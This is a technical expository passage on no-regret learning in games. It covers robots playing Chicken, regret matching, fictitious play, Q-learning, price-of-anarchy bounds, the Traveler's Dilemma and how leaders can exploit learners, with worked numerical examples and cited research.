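| Round | First robot goes straight | Second robot goes straight | Chance of a crash | Each robot goes straight, equal starts | Chance of a crash, equal starts |
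|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 30.9% | 13.1% | 40.1% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 19.7% | 6.7% | 28.2% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 29.8% | 9.3% | 2.8% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| 32 | 74.4% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 10.5% | 1.1% |

In the unequal pair, both robots become less likely to go straight at first, because each faces an opponent that goes straight far more than 10% of the time. The second robot's probability falls faster because the first robot is more likely to go straight. After seven updates, the second robot goes straight less than 10% of the time, and from then on the first robot gains by going straight more often.

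The robots will probably crash at least once while learning. They have 0.64 expected crashes in the first eight rounds, with a 50% chance of at least one, and only 0.13 in all later rounds, for a total of 0.77. The equal pair has 0.78 expected crashes in the first eight rounds, about 11 in the first thousand, and one more every hundred rounds after that.

When steps are small, halving the step roughly doubles both the number of rounds before one robot reliably yields and the number of crashes in those rounds. With the step of 0.00075 tuned for 10,000 rounds, a start at 50% and 40% leads to roughly 90 expected crashes before the second robot reliably yields. The mixed equilibrium would produce 100 crashes in 10,000 rounds, so over that period the unequal pair is hardly better off than the equal one.

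The number of crashes also depends on how boldly both robots start. With η = 0.1, starts of 90% and 80% lead to about 2.1 expected crashes in total, and starts of 5% and 4% lead to about 0.23. The bolder robot wins in both cases. Once play has settled, winning earns 2 points more per round than yielding, so each firm would like its robot to start a little bolder than the other, although the robots would crash less if both started low.

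### Why the robot that starts ahead stays ahead

The proof follows the gap between the two robots' log-odds.

1. Subtracting one update from the other shows that the gap grows by ηL(x − y) in each round. It therefore never shrinks, and the robot that starts ahead stays ahead.
2. Suppose that x is above 1/L and y is below it. The first robot's log-odds then rise and the second's fall, which strengthens both movements. The probabilities approach 1 and 0 exponentially fast.
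3. Suppose instead that both are on the same side of 1/L. If just one of them crosses it in some round, step 2 applies from then on.
4. Both might jump across 1/L in the same round. A single update changes the log-odds by a limited amount, so this can happen only when both are near 1/L, where the gap between them must be small. Each joint jump widens the gap by at least a fixed percentage, so only finitely many can occur.
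5. Both might also stay on the same side forever. They would then both move steadily towards 1/L and the gap would shrink to zero, which step 1 rules out.

When the robots start at 50% and 40%, the bound in step 4 allows up to 36 joint jumps, but none occurs. The proof gives no overall rate of convergence when both robots start on the same side of 1/L.

If the robots start equal, the gap between them stays zero, so a single number describes both. Each update multiplies its distance from the equilibrium, measured in log-odds, by a factor between 1 − ηL/4 and 1. For η below 8/L, this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the distance shrinks.

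With larger steps, equal robots can overshoot together. Wang and colleagues construct a family of examples, one of which corresponds to Chicken with L = 2 and a step of about 5.25. In that example, each robot has an 88% chance of going straight in one round and a 12% chance in the next. They crash in 39.5% of rounds on average, which is above the cap of one third for no-regret agents in this game.

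The limit of 8/L is safe but often stricter than necessary. Solving the update equations shows that swings repeating every two rounds exist only for steps above 2L/(L − 1). This threshold equals 8/L when L = 2, but when L = 10 it is about 2.2, while 8/L is 0.8.

### What the theorem leaves out

The swinging robots have lasting regret because exponential weights with a fixed step is not strictly a no-regret rule. It is guaranteed to be one only if the step shrinks over time or is tuned to the number of rounds. A fixed step makes little difference when two robots settle at a Nash equilibrium, because neither has any regret there, but a hostile opponent could exploit it.

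The proof also holds only if both robots use the same step. In a trial calculation with L = 10, both robots start with a 50% probability of going straight, but the first uses a step of 0.05 and the second a step of 0.2. After four updates, their probabilities are 41% and 6%. The second robot ends up yielding because its larger step makes it retreat sooner. A robot with a step of zero never changes its probability, so it is a committed player.

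Wang and colleagues did not extend the theorem to games with more than two actions, so it does not cover a robot that can slow down as well as go straight or yield. In their preliminary simulations of games with more actions, play converged in many cases but not all.

### Copies of one agent

Two copies of the same program are the natural example of players with equal starts, and their outcome hardly depends on which no-regret rule they run. Suppose that in each round both copies have the same probability of going straight and draw their moves independently. Let m be the average of that probability over many rounds, and c the share of rounds with a crash. Each copy then wins, by going straight while the other swerves, in a share m − c of rounds.

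- A copy has no regret about yielding only if m − c ≥ (L − 1)c, so c is at most m/L.
- It has no regret about going straight only if (L − 1)(m − c) is at least 1 − 2m + c, the share of rounds in which both yield. So c is at most ((L + 1)m − 1)/L.
- In each round, the chance of a crash is the square of the probability of going straight. An average of squares is never below the square of the average, so c is at least m².

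The first and third conditions together require m to be at most 1/L, and the second and third require it to be at least 1/L. So m = 1/L and c = 1/L², and the probability can't keep varying from round to round. With L = 10, such copies crash in one round out of a hundred for as long as they play. That rate is far below the cap.

Even a tiny difference between the copies would end this. Near the mixed equilibrium, under exponential weights with η = 0.1, the gap between their log-odds grows by 9% per round, so it doubles about every eight rounds. If one copy starts at 50% and the other a billionth lower, their strategies clearly differ after about 200 rounds, with about three crashes expected in total.

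Real robots would split much sooner, because they see each other's moves rather than each other's probabilities. Suppose two copies each start with a 50% chance of going straight. With probability one half, one goes straight and the other yields on the first morning. The log-odds of going straight then rise by 0.1 for the copy that went straight and fall by 0.9 for the other.

Chance can also overturn a head start. If the first robot starts with a 50% chance of going straight and the second with 40%, the first leads by 0.4 in log-odds. With a larger step, one morning on which only the second robot goes straight shifts the gap by 1 and puts it ahead. With the tuned step of 0.00075, the second robot would have to go straight alone on 54 more mornings than the first to catch up. Smaller steps therefore make the starting point more likely to decide the outcome, but the robots crash more often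 while they learn.

*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) studies a continuous-time version of exponential weights and related rules, in which random shocks constantly disturb the running totals. It proves that play can settle only at a pure Nash equilibrium, however small the shocks, and that only strict equilibria are stable. In Chicken, noise therefore keeps play from settling at the mixed equilibrium and leaves the two outcomes in which one robot yields.

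Which outcomes are stable depends on how noise enters the model. Cauvin and colleagues contrast their model with an older one by Foster and Young, in which players imitate one another and noise disturbs the imitation. With enough of this noise, every pure outcome of any game becomes stable, which in Chicken would include the crash.

The noise must also differ between the copies. If both use the same random seed, they always draw the same move, so neither ever wins alone. Their log-odds rise by η on each morning when both yield and fall by 9η after each crash, so in the long run they crash on one morning in ten, which is ten times the rate for copies with independent draws and nearly twice the cap. The cap doesn't apply because each robot now faces an opponent that copies its every move, and no rule can keep its regret below 0.9 against such an opponent.

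Language models may come close to this case. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models for open-ended answers, such as a city or a letter. When rewarded for giving different answers, two people still gave the same answer 4% of the time, and two copies of one model did so 27% of the time. When rewarded for matching, people matched 31% of the time and copies 72%.

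The models' written reasoning often described the right strategy, such as choosing something obscure, but copies tended to pick the same obscure thing. Copies matched less often when the researchers raised the temperature (which makes a model's output more random), gave them different personas, or told them to write a long list and pick from it at random. Pairing different models also reduced matching. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its reasoning but hardly changed the results. People were still better at differing than the models were, even when the models ran at extreme temperatures.

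Participants in this experiment didn't care who gave which answer, and they didn't learn over repeated rounds. The experiment is therefore evidence of how similarly copies behave at the outset, and doesn't show where they would end up in Chicken. But if copies choose so similarly even when they would do better by choosing differently, their random choices may be far from independent, and two such robots could crash more often than we would expect from their individual probabilities.

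### Regret matching

Regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its positive regret, can break ties with less risk of a crash than exponential weights. Suppose two robots again start with a 50% and a 40% probability of going straight, with L = 10 and each seeing the other's probabilities. After the first round, both have a negative tally for going straight, −1.5 for the first robot and −2.4 for the second, so both yield. Each round in which both yield adds 1 to these tallies. After round 3, the first robot's tally is positive while the second's is still negative, so in round 4 only the first may go straight, with probability 25%. This lowers the second robot's tally further. By round 8, the first robot always goes straight, and the second has yielded since round 2. The robots could have crashed only in the first round, with probability 20%.

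Game-playing programs often use a variant called regret matching+, which resets every negative tally to zero after each round. The reset erases most of the difference between the two robots. They yield together in round 2 and then go straight with probabilities of 40% and 38% in round 3. They keep alternating, with the probability of going straight peaking lower each time, until the second robot gives way after about a dozen rounds. The expected number of crashes is 0.57 in total, compared with 0.2 for plain regret matching and 0.77 for exponential weights with η = 0.1.

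In larger games, the reset is an advantage. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret matching+ gets within ε of a Nash equilibrium in any potential game after on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, if the players update in turn. Plain regret matching can take exponentially many rounds, even in two-player games where both players want the same thing, because a player may take that long to retry a good action whose tally is very negative. In the Chicken example, the same slowness keeps the second robot yielding while the first takes over.

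Anagnostides and colleagues also show that, in a symmetric potential game, copies of an agent that start regret matching+ with the same strategy and update simultaneously keep playing identical strategies and approach a symmetric equilibrium. In Chicken, the symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is an older rule in which each player assumes the other will choose each move as often as it has in the past, and plays the best reply. In Chicken, a player following this rule goes straight if the other has gone straight in less than 1/L of past rounds, and yields if the other has done so more often. If the robots make different moves in the first round, they repeat them forever and never crash.

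If the robots make the same first move, they can keep making the same moves. Suppose L = 10, both go straight in round 1, and each yields when the two actions look equally good. Both then yield until they have gone straight in fewer than one in ten rounds, so they go straight together in round 12 and every ten rounds after that. They crash in 10% of rounds and have a regret of 0.9, the same as the copies with a shared seed.

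Each robot goes straight in a tenth of rounds, as in the mixed equilibrium, but the crash rate is ten times as high, which can't be seen from the frequencies alone. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* cites Miyasawa's 1961 result that fictitious play converges in two-player games with two actions each, but this convergence concerns each player's separate frequencies. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) calls this weak learning, and uses "strong learning" only when the strategies played in each round converge too.

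The robots can escape if they toss a coin whenever the two actions look equally good. With L = 10, they face such a tie every ten rounds, and each time they have an even chance of choosing differently. Once they do, one of them always yields from then on. On average they crash twice in total, including the crash in round 1. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) shows that fictitious play with random tie-breaking eventually coordinates in simple cooperative games.

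But this remedy works only if ties occur. If L is irrational, no record of past play makes the two actions exactly equally good. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk rule out ties this way in a coordination game with payoffs of 1 and √2, where the players miscoordinate forever and each has a regret of at least 0.59. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) concludes that miscoordination remains a general problem for fictitious play despite such remedies, particularly in games that reward players for choosing different actions.

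### Q-learning with constant exploration

A simple Q-learner keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and moves it part of the way towards each new payoff, so older payoffs count for less. In the Boltzmann version, the learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(estimate/T), where the temperature T sets how much it explores. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, show that, in the limit of small learning steps, two such agents always settle on fixed action probabilities if T stays constant and above zero. These probabilities generally aren't a Nash equilibrium, because the agents never stop exploring.

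In games like Chicken, Kianercy and Galstyan find up to three rest points at low temperatures and only one at high temperatures. With L = 10 and the same temperature T for both robots, the change comes at T ≈ 2.04 by their equations. Below that, if the robots start with different probabilities of going straight, one ends up mostly going straight and the other mostly yielding. Above it, both end up with the same probability of going straight wherever they start.

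| Temperature T | Unequal starts: robots go straight | Crash rate | Equal starts: each goes straight | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% and 0% | near 0 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 73% and 0.2% | 0.1% | 22% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 32% and 32% | 10.4% | 32% | 10.4% |

At T = 3, the robots crash at about twice the maximum long-run rate for two no-regret agents. If a designer leaves exploration at this level, that cap no longer applies, even though the robots' behaviour looks stable.

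If the two robots have different temperatures, the one with the lower temperature can end up yielding. If the first robot has T = 10 and the second has T = 0.5, the first barely responds to payoffs and goes straight about half the time, so the second learns to yield almost always, wherever they start. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) describes a similar effect in coordination games such as the Stag Hunt. If either agent explores enough, both end up at the equilibrium that is safer when each is unsure what the other will do, regardless of where they started or how the other agent explores.

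## How bad can no-regret outcomes be in larger games?

Besides going straight or yielding, a real robot at the gap might back up, creep forward or drive ahead too fast to stop in time. When players have a third action, some coarse correlated equilibria may not be correlated equilibria, so vanishing external regret can guarantee less than it does in Chicken.

An action is strictly dominated if another action, or a random mixture of others, earns more whatever the other players do. No correlated equilibrium includes such an action, because a player told to use it would gain by switching. Coarse correlated equilibria can include strictly dominated actions. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), a paper on poker programs, gives a small example in which one player uses a dominated action a quarter of the time.

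### Dominated actions without regret

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that players can have no regret while playing only dominated actions. In their game, two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each letter also has a penalised version, A− or B−, which matches in the same way but reduces the payoff of the player who picks it by ε. Whatever the other player does, A earns ε more than A−, and B earns ε more than B−, so both penalised versions are strictly dominated.

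Suppose the players choose (A−, A−) in half of the rounds and (B−, B−) in the other half. Then

- each player earns 1 − ε per round;
- always playing A, or always playing B, would match half the time and earn 1/2;
- always playing A−, or always playing B−, would earn 1/2 − ε.

Neither player has any regret as long as ε is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.1, each player's average regret is −0.4, so even the best fixed action would have earned 0.4 less per round. This is because a fixed action gives up the coordination between the players, which is worth more than the penalty. Each player could still do better by keeping the letter and dropping the minus sign. External regret leaves out this change because it only compares play with fixed actions, but swap regret includes it and equals ε per round here.

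Something similar can happen at the gap. Suppose a robot can go straight either by edging forward, ready to brake, or by barging. If both robots go and at least one is ready to brake, they stop nose to nose and lose about 2 points each. Barging wastes energy, which takes off an extra 0.1 points, and if both barge, they crash and lose 10 points each. The table gives the payoff of the robot that picks the row.

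| | Other barges | Other edges forward | Other yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Barge** | −10 | −2.1 | 0.9 |
| **Edge forward** | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Yield** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Edging forward is better than barging whatever the other robot does, so no correlated equilibrium includes a crash. If the robots follow the 19-morning script from ordinary Chicken, with each edging forward on the mornings it wins and both barging on the morning they crash, each loses 10 points per cycle. Against the same moves by the other robot, always yielding would also have lost 10, always edging forward 11 and always barging 20.8. Neither robot has any external regret, yet they crash on one morning in 19, the maximum that no external regret allows in ordinary Chicken, even though better brakes have made crashing pointless. A robot that measured its swap regret would find that edging forward instead of barging would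 have saved 8 points per cycle, or 0.42 per morning.

In auctions, a bad coarse equilibrium can reduce the seller's revenue. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two bidders both value the item at 1, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose that in each auction both bid the same amount, drawn with equal probability from 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each then earns 0.271 per auction on average. A bidder who switched to the best fixed bid, just above 0.46, would win half the auctions and earn less than 0.27, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The seller collects 0.46 per auction on average, compared with about 1 in every correlated equilibrium.

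Agents whose regret vanishes unusually fast are no safer in this respect. In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues constructed agents that play a dominated action in every round while their average regret shrinks like 1/n, the best possible rate. In their example, two agents each need one of two machines. An agent loses 1 point per round if it has a machine to itself and 2 if it shares. It can also add a useless third resource, which loses it another ε points, where ε is below 1/2. The agents use different machines and swap every round, but always add the useless resource, so each loses 1 + ε per round. An agent that stayed on one machine and dropped the extra resource would share half the time and lose more, 1.5 per round on average.

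The agents follow the same kind of script as the robots that reach the cap in Chicken, and each needs to know only its own part and the costs it should observe. The example also holds if the costs change slightly, because both agents strictly prefer the script to every fixed action.

Some standards of regret fall between external and swap regret in strictness, and ordinary gradient methods automatically meet some of them. Piliouras and colleagues show that one of these standards, proximal regret, still allows dominated actions. In their example, two players with three actions each always choose the same action as each other. In a fifth of the rounds, that action earns 0.2 less than another would, whatever the opponent does.

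### Why ordinary learning rules drop dominated actions

Nobody has a reason to write such a script, and ordinary learning rules don't behave this way. Many of them, including exponential weights, are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Kolumbus and Nisan use a definition from earlier work, which says that in a run of T rounds, if one action's total so far is more than γT below another's, the rule must choose it with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as T grows.

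It follows quickly that such a rule drops dominated actions:

1. Suppose an action earns at least δ less than another in every round. After t rounds, its total is at least δt behind.
2. Once t exceeds γT/δ, the gap is larger than γT, so the rule chooses the dominated action with probability at most γ.
3. The action therefore takes up at most a share γ/δ + γ of all rounds on average, which goes to zero.

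If only a mixture dominates the action, at least one action in the mixture must be δt ahead after t rounds, so the same proof works.

For exponential weights, the weight of a dominated action relative to the better one is at most exp(−ηδt) after t rounds. With η = 0.1, a robot would barge about 100 times at most, however long it plays. But a rule tuned for many rounds learns slowly, and it is slowest to give up a dominated action that is only slightly worse. For 10,000 rounds and three actions, the tuned η is about 0.00095. If the other robot always yields, barging is worse than edging forward by only 0.1 per round, and the robot still barges 28% of the time at the end. If the other robot behaves as in the script and barges on one morning in 19, barging is worse by 0.52 per round on average, and its final weight is less than 1% of the weight of edging forward.

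When everyone drops dominated actions, other actions may become dominated. An action is rationalizable if it survives every round of this elimination. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that only rationalizable actions survive under a broad class of reinforcement rules in continuous time. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's result on two-player dominance-solvable games also extends to exponential weights.

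How long this takes is less certain. According to *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022), early results on repeated elimination had no finite-time guarantees. A 2017 result showed that Hedge drops dominated actions in finite time, but not those that become dominated only after others are eliminated. Some researchers have therefore designed rules specifically for repeated elimination, such as Exp3-DH, which finds mostly rationalizable play at a polynomial rate but has no regret guarantee.

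Kolumbus and Nisan also show that if the record of play between two mean-based no-regret agents converges to a single distribution, that distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which no action is even weakly dominated against the moves the other player actually makes. In a first-price auction, this leaves only outcomes in which the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the other bidder's value. In simulations, agents running multiplicative weights reached this outcome, though very slowly when both had the same value. Agents therefore reach the four-bid equilibrium only if they follow a script or some other unusual rule.

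The extra property does not rule out every crash. In ordinary Chicken neither action is dominated, and the faulty light passes this test too.

### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure how bad equilibria can be with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost to all players in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any joint action could achieve. In 2009, Tim Roughgarden showed that for some games, a single inequality bounds this ratio for every kind of equilibrium discussed so far.

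Let C(s) be the total cost of a joint action s, and let s* be the joint action with the lowest total cost. Imagine that each player in turn switches from its part of s to its part of s*, while the others stay put. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all such pairs, the players' costs after these separate switches add up to

Σ over i of cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s),

where s₋ᵢ stands for what everyone except player i does in s, and μ is below 1. Piliouras and colleagues give the definition for any two joint actions, but the bound needs only the case where s* is the best one.

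The proof uses no more than external regret. A player with no regret pays, on average, no more than it would have paid by always playing its part of s*. Adding this up over the players and applying the inequality to every round gives

average C ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × average C,

so the average total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the lowest possible. If each of m players still has an average regret of e, this adds at most me/(1 − μ). The players don't need to settle down, know the best outcome or use the same rule.

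The standard application is to congestion games, in which players choose sets of resources, such as the roads on a route, and each resource costs more when more players use it. Suppose each resource costs every user an amount equal to the number of users. Let z be the number of players using a resource in s, and y the number using it in s*. A player that switches to it pays at most z + 1, so the costs after all the separate switches add up to at most y(z + 1) on that resource. For whole numbers,

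y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Since y² and z² are the resource's total costs in s* and s, the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The total cost for no-regret players is therefore at most 5/2 times the lowest possible total. The same bound holds for all affine costs ax + b with a and b nonnegative.

This bound is tight. Piliouras and colleagues give a three-player example with an equilibrium where every player has a delay of 5, although all three could have a delay of 2. The bound is also useful. If a road planner knows that drivers have no regret, the planner can be sure that average delays are at most two and a half times the lowest achievable, however else the drivers behave.

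The guarantee is stronger when there are so many drivers that no single driver affects the traffic. Piliouras and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Avrim Blum and co-authors that no-regret play then brings the daily traffic close to an equilibrium.

### Why the ratio says little about crashes

Chicken also has a smoothness bound, but a rather uninformative one. Measure each robot's cost as its shortfall from the best payoff of 1, and take both yielding as the best outcome, with a total cost of 2. For L = 10, the inequality holds with λ = 1.45 and μ = 0.05:

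| Joint action | Sum of costs after separate switches to yielding | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 4 | 2.9 + 1.1 = 4 |
| One goes straight | 3 | 2.9 + 0.1 = 3 |
| Both yield | 2 | 2.9 + 0.1 = 3 |

The ratio is therefore at most 1.45/0.95, or about 1.53, and the faulty light reaches exactly this bound. For general L, the same calculation gives (3L − 1)/(2L − 1), which is close to 1.5 when L is large. Like the earlier comparison with the mixed equilibrium, this ratio does not indicate how often the robots crash.

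The ratio also depends on which payoff the analyst counts as zero cost. If cost is the shortfall from 10 instead of from 1, the ratio at the cap falls to 1.05. If cost is the shortfall from 0.01, which gives a winning robot a negative cost, the ratio rises to about 54. The robots crash on 5.3% of mornings in each case. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the robots' incentives, their regret or the moves of any rule that compares payoffs.

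Piliouras and colleagues make the same criticism of the 5/2 bound for congestion games, which requires that b is not negative. A machine that takes one second for the first job and two for each later one, because it must cool down between jobs, has a cost of 2x − 1. This cost is positive for one or more jobs, but b is −1, so the bound doesn't apply. In another of their examples, two agents choose between two machines, and each agent has a cost of 0.0001 if it is alone and 0.01 if they share. If both pick at random, which is an equilibrium, the expected total cost is 50.5 times the lowest possible, and other choices of costs can make this ratio as large as you like.

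They also argue that a good ratio can hide terrible outcomes for every agent. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on a road equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver has a delay of 50 if they split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. The total delay in the second case is only twice the minimum, so it counts as near-optimal by the 5/2 standard. But a driver who picks a road at random can expect a delay of at most 50.5 whatever the others do, so all 100 drivers are far worse off than this safety level.

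The objection is right about the ratio but does not apply to no-regret agents. Each of the other 99 drivers takes one of the two roads every round, so at least one road has averaged 49.5 of them or fewer. Always taking that road would have cost at most 50.5 per round on average. A no-regret driver's average cost is therefore no higher than this, so the drivers can't keep crowding onto one road. Similarly, a robot in Chicken can always guarantee −1 by yielding, and at the cap it gets −0.53. Unlike a bound on the total cost, an external-regret guarantee directly protects each agent's safety level.

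### Bad equilibria that learners leave

A worst-case bound may be too pessimistic if learning agents never end up in the worst case. In 2009, Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos studied players in congestion games who follow the continuous-time limit of exponential weights. They showed that these players avoid unstable mixed equilibria from almost every starting point and typically reach pure ones. The new work extends this avoidance result to the worst pure equilibria in two textbook examples.

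In the three-player example with costs of 5 and 2, each player chooses between a good set of two resources and a bad set of three. When the other two players both choose the bad set, either set costs the third player 5, so nobody gains by switching alone. If the other two choose the good set with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the bad set costs the third player 2q₁ + 2q₂ more than the good one, so the good set is better whenever either probability is above zero. Exponential weights gives every action some probability, so play moves away from the bad equilibrium.

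In the example with the two machines, the ratio of 50.5 comes entirely from the mixed equilibrium. Almost every starting point leads the agents to different machines, at the lowest possible cost. But learning doesn't always find the best outcome. Piliouras and colleagues also describe a game with two stable equilibria, where each agent's cost is 1 in the better equilibrium and 2 in the worse one. If the starting probabilities are random, learning leads to the worse equilibrium 26% of the time.

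The repelling equilibria in these examples depend on exact ties between costs. Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that if small changes to the costs break these ties, the bad equilibrium may attract a tiny set of starting points. Stability also doesn't guarantee low costs. For example, the equilibrium in which both agents incur a cost of 2 is stable.

Ordinary learning can also do worse than the bound if its regret stays large. The drivers described earlier, for example, overreact to delays and keep switching roads together. Suppose they choose between two identical roads whose delay grows like the number of cars to the power p. As their steps get larger, nearly everyone ends up on the same road each day, and their delays approach 2ᵖ times the best possible, which is 16 times for p = 4. A driver who had stayed on one road would have found it nearly empty every other day, so the drivers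 have large regret and the no-regret bounds don't apply.

### Almost aligned agents in the Traveler's Dilemma

Total cost counts only the players, but others may care about the outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that provide a service together. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the overall quality of the service is the lower of the two. Humanity, which is not a player, wants the overall quality to be high. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if both chose the same.

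If both choose 7, each earns 9. But an agent that lowers its choice to 6 earns 10, and the other then does better by choosing 5. Each agent keeps gaining by undercutting the other until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each earns 2 and the service is worthless. This game is called the Traveler's Dilemma. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the range of qualities, so the agents can be almost perfectly aligned with humanity and still have the worst outcome as their only equilibrium.

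Having no external regret does not by itself guarantee that agents converge to this equilibrium, although Conitzer and Oesterheld write that typical learning algorithms, including no-regret learning, would do so. Suppose both agents choose 7 in two of every three rounds and 5 in the third. Each earns 25/3, or 8.33, on average. The table shows what fixed choices would have earned against the same moves.

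| Fixed choice | Against 7 | Against 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 5 | 7.67 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 8.33 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Lower choices earn even less. Neither agent has any regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its average quality is 6.33 out of 7. Brown and colleagues show how to construct a pair of no-regret algorithms that reaches it.

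The claim is true for swap regret. In the same pattern, choosing 6 instead of 7 and 4 instead of 5 would earn one more point in every round, so each agent's swap regret is at least 1. A general argument rules out every other pattern too. Let k be the highest quality that either agent ever chooses in a correlated equilibrium, suppose it is above 0, and consider an agent told to choose it:

- If the other agent sometimes chooses k at the same time, choosing k − 1 instead gains 1 in those cases and never loses anything.
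- If the other always chooses less, matching the highest of its choices gains 2 whenever the other makes that choice, and never loses anything.

Either way the agent would switch, so both must always choose 0.

This is also true for mean-based rules such as exponential weights, even though they are designed only to control external regret. In this game, 0 is the only rationalizable action, and these rules eliminate the others one after another. Two agents that start by picking all eight qualities equally often first move towards the middle, because 3 and 4 earn the most against such an opponent, 4.5 on average, while 0 and 7 earn only 3.75. They then undercut each other down to 0.

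A stricter regret standard can therefore help or harm, depending on the game. For the robots that can edge forward, vanishing swap regret rules out crashes that are possible when only external regret vanishes. In the Traveler's Dilemma, vanishing swap regret rules out every outcome in which the service has any value.

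## What happens when one side commits or plays strategically?

All the results so far concern agents that learn. Suppose instead that one firm commits its robot to going straight every morning, whatever the other robot does. Against this robot, yielding earns −1 and going straight earns −10. If the other robot goes straight on a share c of mornings, it crashes each time and its average regret is 9c per morning. A no-regret agent must therefore learn to yield.

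If the learner uses exponential weights with step size η = 0.1 and starts with a 50% chance of going straight, that chance falls to 29%, 14% and 6% over the next three mornings, and the robots crash about once in total. With the step size tuned for 10,000 mornings, they crash about 100 times. These crashes also hurt the committed robot, whose running total stays below zero for roughly the first 1,100 mornings and whose average over all 10,000 is 0.89. Once the learner reliably yields, the committed robot gains 1 point every morning and the learner loses 1.

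### The Stackelberg value

In the Stackelberg version of a game, one player, the leader, first announces a strategy, which may be random, and the other, the follower, then plays a best reply. The leader's Stackelberg value is the highest average payoff it can get this way, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

In Chicken with L = 10, the follower yields if the leader goes straight with probability at least 1/10. The leader's average payoff then equals its probability of going straight, so it does best to go straight every time. Each player's Stackelberg value is therefore 1.

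A leader can commit to a strategy without announcing it to a no-regret agent, because the agent learns how to respond by playing. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret agent. The leader shifts its strategy slightly so that the reply it wants is better for the agent than every other reply by some margin. Each time the agent chooses a different reply, its total regret grows by at least that margin, so such rounds must become rare. The proof assumes that the agent has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that never earns more than some alternative.

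The guarantee can fail when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg value. The usual definition of that value assumes that the followers reply with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which no-regret agents need not do. If the definition allows a correlated equilibrium instead, the leader can again secure the resulting value.

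### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

A leader can do even better against some learners. This game comes from Deng and colleagues, with one small payoff set to 0.1. The leader picks the row and gets the first number in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the leader a payoff of −2. If the leader commits to Bottom at most half the time, no reply gives it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

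The leader can still earn almost 1 per round by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The table shows 1,000 rounds against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Total for Left at the end | Total for Middle | Total for Right | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
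| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Middle would have been the learner's best reply in the last 450 rounds, but the learner doesn't choose it because Middle's total still includes the losses from the first half. The leader averages 0.9 per round. The learner earns 0 in total and has no regret, since no fixed action would have earned more. Exponential weights and other mean-based rules switch more gradually, but the leader can exploit all of them in the same way over a long enough game.

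This manipulation would fail against a learner that controls its swap regret. The manipulated learner would have earned 1 point more in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right if it had played Middle instead, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round. Hartline explains that a learner that controls swap regret keeps a separate record for Right, which is almost empty when the learner switches to Right, so Middle soon looks better.

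Deng and colleagues prove that this protection holds in general. Across all the rounds in which the learner plays some action b, the leader's moves amount to a mixed strategy. If the learner has no swap regret, b is a best reply to that mixture. The leader could have committed to the mixture from the start, so it averages no more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same is true for each of the learner's actions, and hence for the whole game.

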